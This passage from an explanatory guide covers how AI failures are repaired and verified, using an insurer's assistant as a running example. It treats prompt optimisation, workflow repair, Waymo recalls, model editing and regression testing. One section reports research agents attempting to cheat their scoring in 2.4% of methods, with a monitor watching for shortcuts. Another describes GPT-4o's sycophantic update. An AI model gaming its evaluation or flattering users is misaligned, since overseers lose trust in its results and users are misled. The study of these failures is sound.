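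But better instructions can't repair every failure. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, tested GEPA on failures in workflows, which are chains of language model calls, searches, code and other tools. GEPA repaired 58.8% of the failures. SCOPE, a later method that also rewrites prompts, repaired 52.9%, and ReCreate, which can also change the agent's structure, repaired 59.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to faulty settings and connections between components, which rewording prompts can't correct. Their own method competes with these three, but the explanation is plausible.

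Automatic improvement can also produce an instruction that does better on the test conversations but not on new ones. Suppose the software tries 50 versions of an instruction, each with a true success rate of 80%, and scores each on 50 conversations. If the scores vary independently, the best version will typically score about 92% by luck. The language model may also write details of particular cases into the instructions, such as how to answer a widow whose husband died in Portugal. As with a judge model, the developer therefore needs a separate set of conversations for one final test. Both sets should include deliberately chosen rare cases, because 50 random conversations will usually contain none about a deceased policyholder.

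### Recommending repairs to people

AgentFixer leaves the changes to people. It has fifteen detectors, some based on rules and others on judge models, for problems such as contradictory instructions, missing fields and actions that don't match the stated reasoning. The judge models also suggest corrections. The detectors flagged problems in most model calls, including many that did no harm, so the developers had to decide which problems to pursue.

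Mulian and colleagues used the detectors on 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, and then revised CUGA's prompts. They tested the revisions on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites. Testing on a second benchmark reduces the risk that the revisions only fit the cases that inspired them. The share of tasks that CUGA solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium.

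They also counted how individual tasks changed, apparently with a slightly earlier set of revisions. With Llama 4, CUGA solved 12 tasks it had failed before and failed 4 it had solved. With GPT-4o it gained 10 tasks and lost 1, and with Mistral Medium it gained 8 and lost 2. CUGA gained more tasks than it lost with all three models, but only the GPT-4o result is clearly more than chance. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the seven regressions.

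### Rescuing one run

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs a single failed run. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The software substitutes each one and checks whether the run would then succeed, usually by working through the later steps again. If a correction succeeds, the step counts as a cause of the failure. Of the successful corrections, the software keeps the one that changes the step least.

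The method rescued 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The researchers compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. Each percentage is the share of a method's own failed runs that it rescued:

| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
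| Hard questions requiring web search | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical questions requiring web search | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

These results are less useful for a live system than they look. CausalFlow needs a way to determine whether the corrected run succeeded. Tests can do this for a program, but the insurer has no answer key for a conversation in progress. For the web-search tasks, the researchers had a language model predict the outcome instead of rerunning the later steps. They checked 30 repairs by hand for each of the two tasks and found enough false successes to lower the rates to about 20% and 38%.

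The prompt for writing corrections also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the score on the hard web questions by 21 percentage points. The full method had rescued only 21.9% of the failures there, so very little of its success may remain without the answer. In mathematics, the detailed logging that CausalFlow requires lowered the agent's initial accuracy to 75.0%, and the repairs raised it to 88.1%, the same accuracy as a model that simply answered.

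Even a successful correction helps only one customer. If the insurer's assistant searches for a policy under the widow's name, correcting that step and continuing from there gives her the right answer. The next widow will have the same problem unless the insurer changes the search tool or the instructions. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training a model on pairs of wrong and corrected steps, which could prevent later failures, but they didn't test this.

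### Repairing the workflow

FlowFixer, developed by Ma and colleagues, changes the workflow itself, so its repairs also apply to later runs. It first converts the trace into a standard record of each component's inputs, outputs and settings. A language model then writes assertions, which are exact conditions that software can check. For a travel planner, these might require that the itinerary isn't empty, that the planner runs after the search for a travel guide, and that the total cost stays within the user's budget. The researchers use the term "symbolic inference" for deriving these conditions from the trace and testing them.

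The broken assertions and each component's position in the workflow indicate where the failure began. FlowFixer assigns the failure one of 16 causes, chooses a matching repair strategy, and builds a patch by inserting, removing, replacing, appending or swapping parts. It checks the patched workflow for obvious faults before running it. In one case, a question-answering workflow crashed on badly formatted questions. FlowFixer's first patch added a component to check the format, but the next component still took its input from the old source. FlowFixer rejected this patch before running it, and its second patch connected the components correctly.

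Ma and colleagues tested FlowFixer on 443 failures from the workflow platforms Dify, Coze and n8n. It repaired 71.3%, about 12 percentage points more than the best competing method. Without the information it had stored from earlier attempts and earlier cases, it repaired 41.7%, less than any competing method. A company using it for the first time might therefore see worse results.

FlowFixer accepts a patch when the workflow succeeds on the original test inputs. This shows that the patch fixes the known failure, but not that it prevents similar failures or avoids breaking other cases. For example, if the insurer's patch required every customer to give a date of death, it would fix the widow's case but break thousands of ordinary conversations.

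### Preventing the next failure

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests prevention more directly, in agents that find the source of faults in online services made of many small programs. The researchers read traces of wrong diagnoses and catalogued 12 recurring mistakes. Some agents never gathered the decisive evidence, some misread it, and others let unsupported reasoning override it.

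DiagGuard adds two safeguards against these mistakes. The Grounder gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query. The Verifier gives the agent a list of checks at the start and makes it compare its draft conclusion with the evidence at the end. Neither safeguard uses the right answer, so both can work on new incidents.

The researchers kept DiagGuard's rules fixed and tested it on two benchmarks they hadn't used to build the catalogue. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve combinations used only 57 incidents, so the smallest gain amounts to two more correct diagnoses. The largest gain was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. In the most reliable test, which repeated five runs on 400 incidents with one agent, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

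In that test, the average cost per incident rose from $0.09 to $0.16. The Grounder alone produced half the gain for about one extra cent, while the Verifier alone produced slightly less and raised the cost to $0.17. Showing an agent what it can look up may therefore be a better first repair than making it check its work. DiagGuard didn't reduce one of the most important kinds of mistake, misunderstanding what a measurement means. Its rate was 11.8% without DiagGuard and 13.6% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

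### Two Waymo recalls

In 2026 Waymo twice restricted where its driverless taxis could drive while it worked on their software. Both cases led to recalls, which formally notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a safety defect. Waymo owns the whole fleet and could apply the changes itself, so no car had to return to a workshop.

The first recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood carried it into a creek. The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a better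 flood detector alone wouldn't have helped.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The full remedy was still in development as of the 6 May recall report. The restrictions came with a substantial loss of service. After this incident and an earlier one in April, Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio for longer than it had before.

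The restrictions also didn't keep the cars out of floods. In May, Waymo suspended service in six cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads during storms (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). One car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. On 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area that day (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). NHTSA had asked the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy, but Waymo doesn't appear to have announced that remedy.

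The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. The April repair did not prevent a variant of this failure on 18 May, when seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

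Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it could find and correct the causes. On 16 June it began installing software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the software by 29 June.

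A freeway restriction is much easier to enforce than a flood restriction. Freeways are on the map, so software can keep a car off them with near certainty. Floods form and move quickly, so Waymo has to predict where they will occur or stop service across a whole city. The insurer faces a similar trade-off because it can check a policy type more easily than a death.

The freeway recall has a software remedy, but the cars' access to freeways may have changed again. In an unconfirmed report, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), the local outlet Focal News says that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents.

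## Repairs that change the model

The insurer's new instruction would cut mishandled bereavements from 40 a day to 10. If its assistant runs on an open model, the company can try to remove the rest by changing the model's weights. It can retrain the model on more examples of the situation, edit the few weights that seem to hold a wrong fact, or describe the failure and have software search for training that removes it. It must then check that the change fixes the reported case, fixes similar cases, and leaves other behaviour alone. Fixing the reported case proves little, since a model can memorise one message and still mishandle similar ones.

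### Giving rare cases more weight

Ordinary training neglects rare groups because it minimises the average loss. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. In the earlier comparison of two assistants, version A had the better average, but group DRO would favour version B, because B's failure rate in the worst group is 5%, compared with 40% for A. During training, the program keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

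Group DRO has little effect on a network that has already fitted every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. In the original experiments on the CelebA portraits, group DRO alone reached about 41% accuracy in the worst group, no better than ordinary training. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every example, raised worst-group accuracy to about 87%.

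Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson described a repair that needs less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained an image classifier normally, then retrained only its last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers compute. For the retraining they used a small set of images in which every group was equally common. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer had relied too much on the background.

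Both methods can fix similar cases if those cases belong to a group the developer has labelled, and slice discovery can suggest which groups to label. But an assistant that writes free text has no last layer that sorts inputs into a few fixed classes, so its developers mostly change the training examples or how much each example counts in training.

Reweighting is risky when examples are scarce. If 50 of 10,000 training conversations concern a deceased policyholder and the company gives them half the total weight, each one carries 1% of the total. A single wrong reply among them could teach the model a new failure. Extra weight on a few examples can also make the model's probabilities less accurate, as it did in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

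The insurer can write more examples instead. It could correct the replies in 200 failed conversations and have a language model vary the relative, the wording and the documents. It should add conversations in which a living policyholder must confirm something, so that the model can't succeed by never asking for confirmation. It should also mix in ordinary conversations to limit the side effects of narrow fine-tuning. Some similar failures may still remain, as they did in the model that Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired with added data.

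### Rewriting one fact

Model editing means changing a few of a model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour without retraining it. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where the model GPT-2 XL stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they ran it three times:

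1. They gave it the normal sentence and recorded its internal activity at every layer and word.
2. They added random noise to its representation of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They added the noise again but restored one piece of the recorded activity.

If restoring a piece makes "Seattle" likely again, that piece helps carry the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

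ROME treats a matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer represents the Space Needle by a list of numbers k, the key, and multiplying W by k gives a second list, the value, which holds information about the Space Needle. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the software first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. It then changes the matrix:

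W_new = W + (v − W·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that are common in other subjects' keys.

Some overlap between keys remains. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, a subject whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 10% receives 10% of the change. One such disturbance may be harmless, but if 1,000 edits each disturb a fact by 10% in random directions, the total is about √1,000 × 10%, or about three times the size of a full edit.

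MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes many edits at once. It looks for the matrix that minimises

Σ_old ‖W·k_i − m_i‖² + Σ_new ‖W·k_i − m_i‖²

where m_i is the value that should go with key k_i. The first sum preserves existing associations and the second stores the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. The researchers tested it with 10,000 facts:

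| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Edited questions right | Reworded questions right | Unrelated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT seemed to fix the reported facts and their rewordings while leaving unrelated facts almost untouched.

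### Tests that changed opinion

Companies discover a model's factual errors over time, so they can't make all their edits at once. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit one fact after another. As the edits accumulated, both methods increasingly altered facts about other subjects, and eventually the models broke down. With ROME, even a single edit could destabilise a model.

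Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, then questioned the success rates. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering tests and used six methods to correct answers that models had got wrong, applying each correction to a fresh copy of the model. Edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

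The usual tests of model edits were too easy in four ways. They used the same prompt for the edit and the test, gave credit for partly correct answers, and supplied the correct preceding text at each step, so an early mistake couldn't lead to later ones. They also cut off the reply at the length of the right answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, 95.4% of replies cut off this way were right, but only 47.8% were right when replies ran until the model ended them. Without the cutoff, an edited model might name the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize correctly and then repeat his name over and over, or add something false.

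After 1,000 edits in a row, average success across the six methods fell to about 9%. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT also destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge tested. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all of it but corrected only about 2% of the answers.

Edited models may also give the new answer without having learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to edit facts in models, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then gave the models negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one set of facts, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and to 69.4% of the negated ones, where that answer was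 wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that edits create a shortcut from the name to the new answer. They overstate the failure by calling it total on all four datasets, since MEMIT's figure for negated prompts was only 6.2% on one of them. Small models also tend to handle negation badly without editing. However, a true-or-false test also supports the shortcut explanation. Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the same statements to be true.

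### Fine-tuning as the defenders' reply

The strongest results in defence of changing facts in the weights come from a group that includes the lead author of the Mirage study. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. After five groups of 200 facts, the model retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. Ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly, and with it the model learned at least 97% of every group.

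The researchers then restricted training to a small part of the network, usually one matrix in one layer, and called the result LocFT-BF. They let the models write complete answers, as in the Mirage tests. This table shows Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits:

| Method | Edited questions right | Reworded questions right | General ability (57.3 before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |
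| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |

All 3,000 edits take under 15 minutes, at about 0.27 seconds each. The method also worked for 100,000 facts on a model with 72 billion parameters, whose general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. But that model answered just 57.6% of the reworded questions correctly, and a smaller model answered just 11.8% correctly on another dataset. The main tests also didn't include negated or true-or-false questions, so the shortcut objection remains unanswered.

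Later work hasn't settled how many edits a model can take. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its new method preserved general ability better than ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits. But *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models still follow instructions, and its new method's score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and both papers promote their own methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) retrains on earlier edits while adding new ones, and tests complete answers, as the Mirage study recommended.

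Other researchers have gone back to leaving the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that looks up the new fact, adds it to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer. The paper reports better results than existing methods for continual editing.

Editing seems even less suited to the insurer's bereavement problem, because that problem is a behaviour rather than a fact. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used editing to make a model evaluate work as a particular expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts but often failed when the expert's judgement was far from the model's.

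### Training against a described failure

A developer can also describe a bad behaviour and let an AI agent look for training that removes it. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an early agent of this kind, which reduced failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger test, run in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

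They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy;
- obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks);
- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, people selected three to five benchmarks to improve and another to keep hidden. Four agents surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could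 see the result before trying again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. This scoring discourages repairs that fix only the reported form of a failure. When the agents had just one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over to other tests.

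With several benchmarks, the best-scoring method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations run with Petri. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, but full runs on sycophancy closed only about 23 to 29%.

The repairs were less successful at preserving other behaviour. Scores on a test of following exact instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the decline was statistically significant, and with 200 test prompts, a drop of up to about 11 points could go unrejected. Chance might explain any one of the declines, but almost certainly not all ten. An insurer whose assistant must follow detailed procedures could lose more from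 the decline than it gained from the repair.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had up to eight hours. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

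The paper doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and selecting the best of so many favours them by chance alone. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, though one or two rounds of revision might have changed that. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference. The results therefore show that agents can find useful methods cheaply when they have good tests, but they don't show that agents have better ideas than experienced people.

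A second check found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by retraining the same model to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best attempt used 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That score is probably somewhat inflated, because the search used the same kind of audit to pick the best attempt. In the main experiments, larger training sets didn't raise scores, so a few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough for the insurer.

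This procedure still can't handle truly rare failures. The researchers accepted a benchmark only if the original model scored below 90% on it, so the agents had plenty of failures to work on. The insurer's bereavement conversations, which fail 40% of the time, would qualify. If the model made a false statement about a payment only once in a million conversations, the company would first have to find inputs that provoke the error much more often.

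### Faulty data in conventional workflows

A search for better training depends on the quality of its test data. Seydou and Sharma's *DeepFix* (2026), a tool for conventional machine learning, looks for faults in the data and in the trained model. It runs up to 80 standard checks on tables, text or images, such as checks for conflicting labels or for examples that appear in both the training and test sets. Three language model agents interpret the results, and a fourth combines them into a ranked list of likely causes and recommended repairs, which a person then has to make.

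DeepFix has one reported industrial case, a system that estimated food waste from photographs. In that case, 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training set, and the photographs in the two sets differed in brightness and colour. DeepFix recommended splitting the data again and standardising how people took the photographs. Retraining on more examples of the failed cases would have been a waste of time, because the test couldn't have shown whether it helped. One case from a consulting project is weak evidence, and a larger study is still only planned.

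### Choosing a repair

If a failure is harming customers now, the company should start with an instruction, a handover or a block, whatever the cause, because retraining and testing a model usually take days or weeks. After that, the choice depends on whether the cause lies in the weights and how many cases it affects:

| Cause | Cases affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software, tools or retrieved data | Any number | Fix the part around the model |
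| Wrong or missing fact in the weights | A few facts | Let the model look them up; consider editing only if it can't |
| Wrong or missing facts in the weights | Thousands of facts | Look them up, or fine-tune on all of them together |
| Behaviour learned in training | One slice | Try an instruction or handover, then fine-tune on varied examples |
| Behaviour learned in training | Many kinds of input | Build several different tests, then search for a training method or change models |

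For a company that rents its model, the fine-tuning options apply only if the supplier offers fine-tuning.

Even when the cause is in the weights, retraining is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its side effects. Suppose it would halve the insurer's ten remaining daily bereavement failures. At $300 per failure, that would save $1,500 a day. But the insurer also handles 19,900 ordinary conversations a day, and each error in those costs $3, so it would lose money if retraining raised the ordinary failure rate by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

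## Checking that a repair worked and broke nothing else

Suppose the insurer retrains its assistant on varied bereavement conversations, keeps the new instruction, and checks public death records at the start of each claim. It hopes the assistant now mishandles at most 1% of conversations about deceased policyholders, down from 40%. To find out, it can rerun the conversation that revealed the problem, test fresh conversations of the same kind, run a broad set of tests on everything else, release the new version to a few customers, and keep measuring after the full release. The early checks take little effort and catch many bad repairs before they reach any customers.

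### Why the old cases aren't enough

Rerunning the widow's conversation takes minutes, but one clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the old version failed on her messages 40% of the time, it would still get six clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. The wrong payment date appears in only one reply in 1,000, so reaching the same confidence that this failure is fixed takes about 3,000 clean runs.

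A developer might test a repair by rerunning the 40 bereavement conversations that failed yesterday. If every such conversation fails with probability 0.4, about 24 of the 40 will go well the second time even if nothing has changed, because the developer selected only conversations that had failed. Rerunning them on both the old and new versions shows roughly how many would have gone well without the repair.

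The comparison still can't measure how well the repair works if the developer used the same conversations to make the repair. A retrained model can memorise those conversations, and a developer who tries many wordings of an instruction will keep one that happens to work on them. She needs to test the repair on conversations she didn't use to make it.

### How many fresh conversations it takes

To claim with 95% confidence that the new version fails on at most 1% of the slice, the insurer needs 299 fresh conversations without a failure, which is about three days of bereavement traffic. The insurer can replay the customers' messages through the new version before release, and an expert who takes three minutes per conversation can grade them all in about 15 hours.

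One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of conversations needed:

| Failures found | Conversations needed to claim at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to test 300 conversations but extends the test to 475 if it finds one failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, it will approve the repair about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

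A good repair can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, the repair will get through 300 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will do so 74% of the time. The insurer therefore needs either a repair that is much better than its target or a larger test that allows a few failures.

A judge model can reduce how much the expert has to read. If it wrongly flags 3% of good conversations, the expert has to check about nine of 300 conversations. But if the judge catches only 90% of failures, the insurer needs about 333 conversations instead of 300 to support the same claim.

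If a slice is so small that someone has to write the fresh cases, it helps if that person hasn't seen the repair. A developer who has just added a rule about widows will tend to write messages from widows. Even with a writer who hasn't seen the repair, the result applies only to the kinds of message the writer thought of.

### Regressions behind a better average

The repair may also have broken something that used to work. Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to find anything that broke. The insurer's set should contain every failure it has repaired, examples from each important slice, and a random sample of ordinary conversations.

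A comparison of average scores can conceal a great deal. Suppose accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87% | 3% |
| Old version wrong | 5% | 5% |

The new version fixes 50 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 30 questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. The two averages don't reveal this, because the share of newly wrong answers could be anywhere from zero to 8%, the new version's total error rate. If the 50 fixes are all on ordinary questions, where an error costs $3, they save the insurer $150. If even one of the 30 new errors is on a bereavement question, where an error costs $300, the insurer loses money despite the better average.

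Comparing the versions question by question also gives a more sensitive test of whether the improvement is real. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which both versions did equally well and calculates

z = (newly right − newly wrong) / √(newly right + newly wrong)

Here z is 20/√80, or about 2.2, and a value this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a z of only about 1.6. But statistical significance doesn't measure how much the 30 losses matter, so someone has to read them.

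Some of the 30 losses may be due to chance. A language model samples its replies, so even the old version would answer some questions differently if the insurer ran it twice. If 2% of its answers go from right to wrong between two runs, most of the 3% could be noise. Running each of the 30 questions another 20 times on both versions separates the real regressions from the chance ones.

Testing more slices produces more false alarms, as it does in slice discovery. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 14 of the insurer's 288 situations will seem to have got worse after a change that did no harm. The insurer can retest those 14 on fresh conversations before trying to repair them.

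### From image classifiers to language models

Software engineers ran regression tests long before machine learning became common, but they could usually expect a change in one part of a program to leave unrelated parts alone. Retraining, however, can alter any of a model's answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how this affects people who work with a model. Users learn when they can trust it. If an update adds errors in those situations, the team of person and model can do worse even though the model has become more accurate. For instance, the insurer's staff might have stopped checking the assistant's answers about lapsed policies because those were always right.

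Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example above, this is 87/90, or 96.7%. They also proposed adding a penalty during training for errors on examples that the old version got right. Raising the penalty reduces new errors but usually lowers average accuracy somewhat.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers for what they called negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right, because imitating it equally on all examples would also preserve its mistakes. They found that using a group of models instead of a single one reduced negative flips further.

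Language models make these comparisons harder, because a changed reply isn't necessarily worse and somebody has to grade both versions. Recent work still finds regressions. *ReCatcher* (2025), a regression-testing tool for models that write code, found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the imports its programs needed. The revised prompts in *AgentFixer* and the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also caused regressions. An average score or a test of only the intended improvement could have hidden them.

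### Release to a small share of users

A staged release limits the damage from a bad change and exposes the new version to conditions that tests leave out. The insurer chooses the first users at random and adds more only if the results are good. It should compare users on the new version with users on the old one over the same days, because the mix of conversations changes from week to week. It should also keep each customer on one version, so that nobody switches in the middle of a claim.

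A release to 1% of customers covers about 200 conversations a day. If ordinary failures have risen from 0.5% to 2%, the insurer will easily notice, because it will see about 28 in a week instead of the expected seven. But the release includes only one bereavement conversation a day, so collecting 300 would take most of a year. For rare cases like this, the insurer can route half of all the bereavement conversations it recognises to the new version and have 300 in six days, although this leaves out those the assistant doesn't recognise.

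The measurements must also be able to detect any harm the repair causes. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well in its trial with ChatGPT users, but OpenAI withdrew it for sycophancy within days of the full release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

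OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally had good results, including those that measured behaviour. The A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with the old one, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded positively.

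OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and OpenAI had partly trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to get high ratings will probably get them in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it trained its assistant on customer satisfaction scores and then used those scores to judge the accuracy of its advice.

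OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was endorsing users' doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the two-day rollout exposed a very large number of them to the update before anyone could study the early results.

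The company announced several changes to its checks:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- For some updates, volunteers would try an early version and give direct feedback.
- It would broaden its prepared tests, improve its A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of each update.

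When these plans were announced, it was not yet known how well they would work. The sycophancy tests address the known failure. The rule that a tester's doubts can block a release is more useful against unknown failures but harder to apply, because testers will also doubt good updates. After its own regressions in 2026, Anthropic likewise promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change stays in limited use for a set time before wider release.

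### Measuring after the full release

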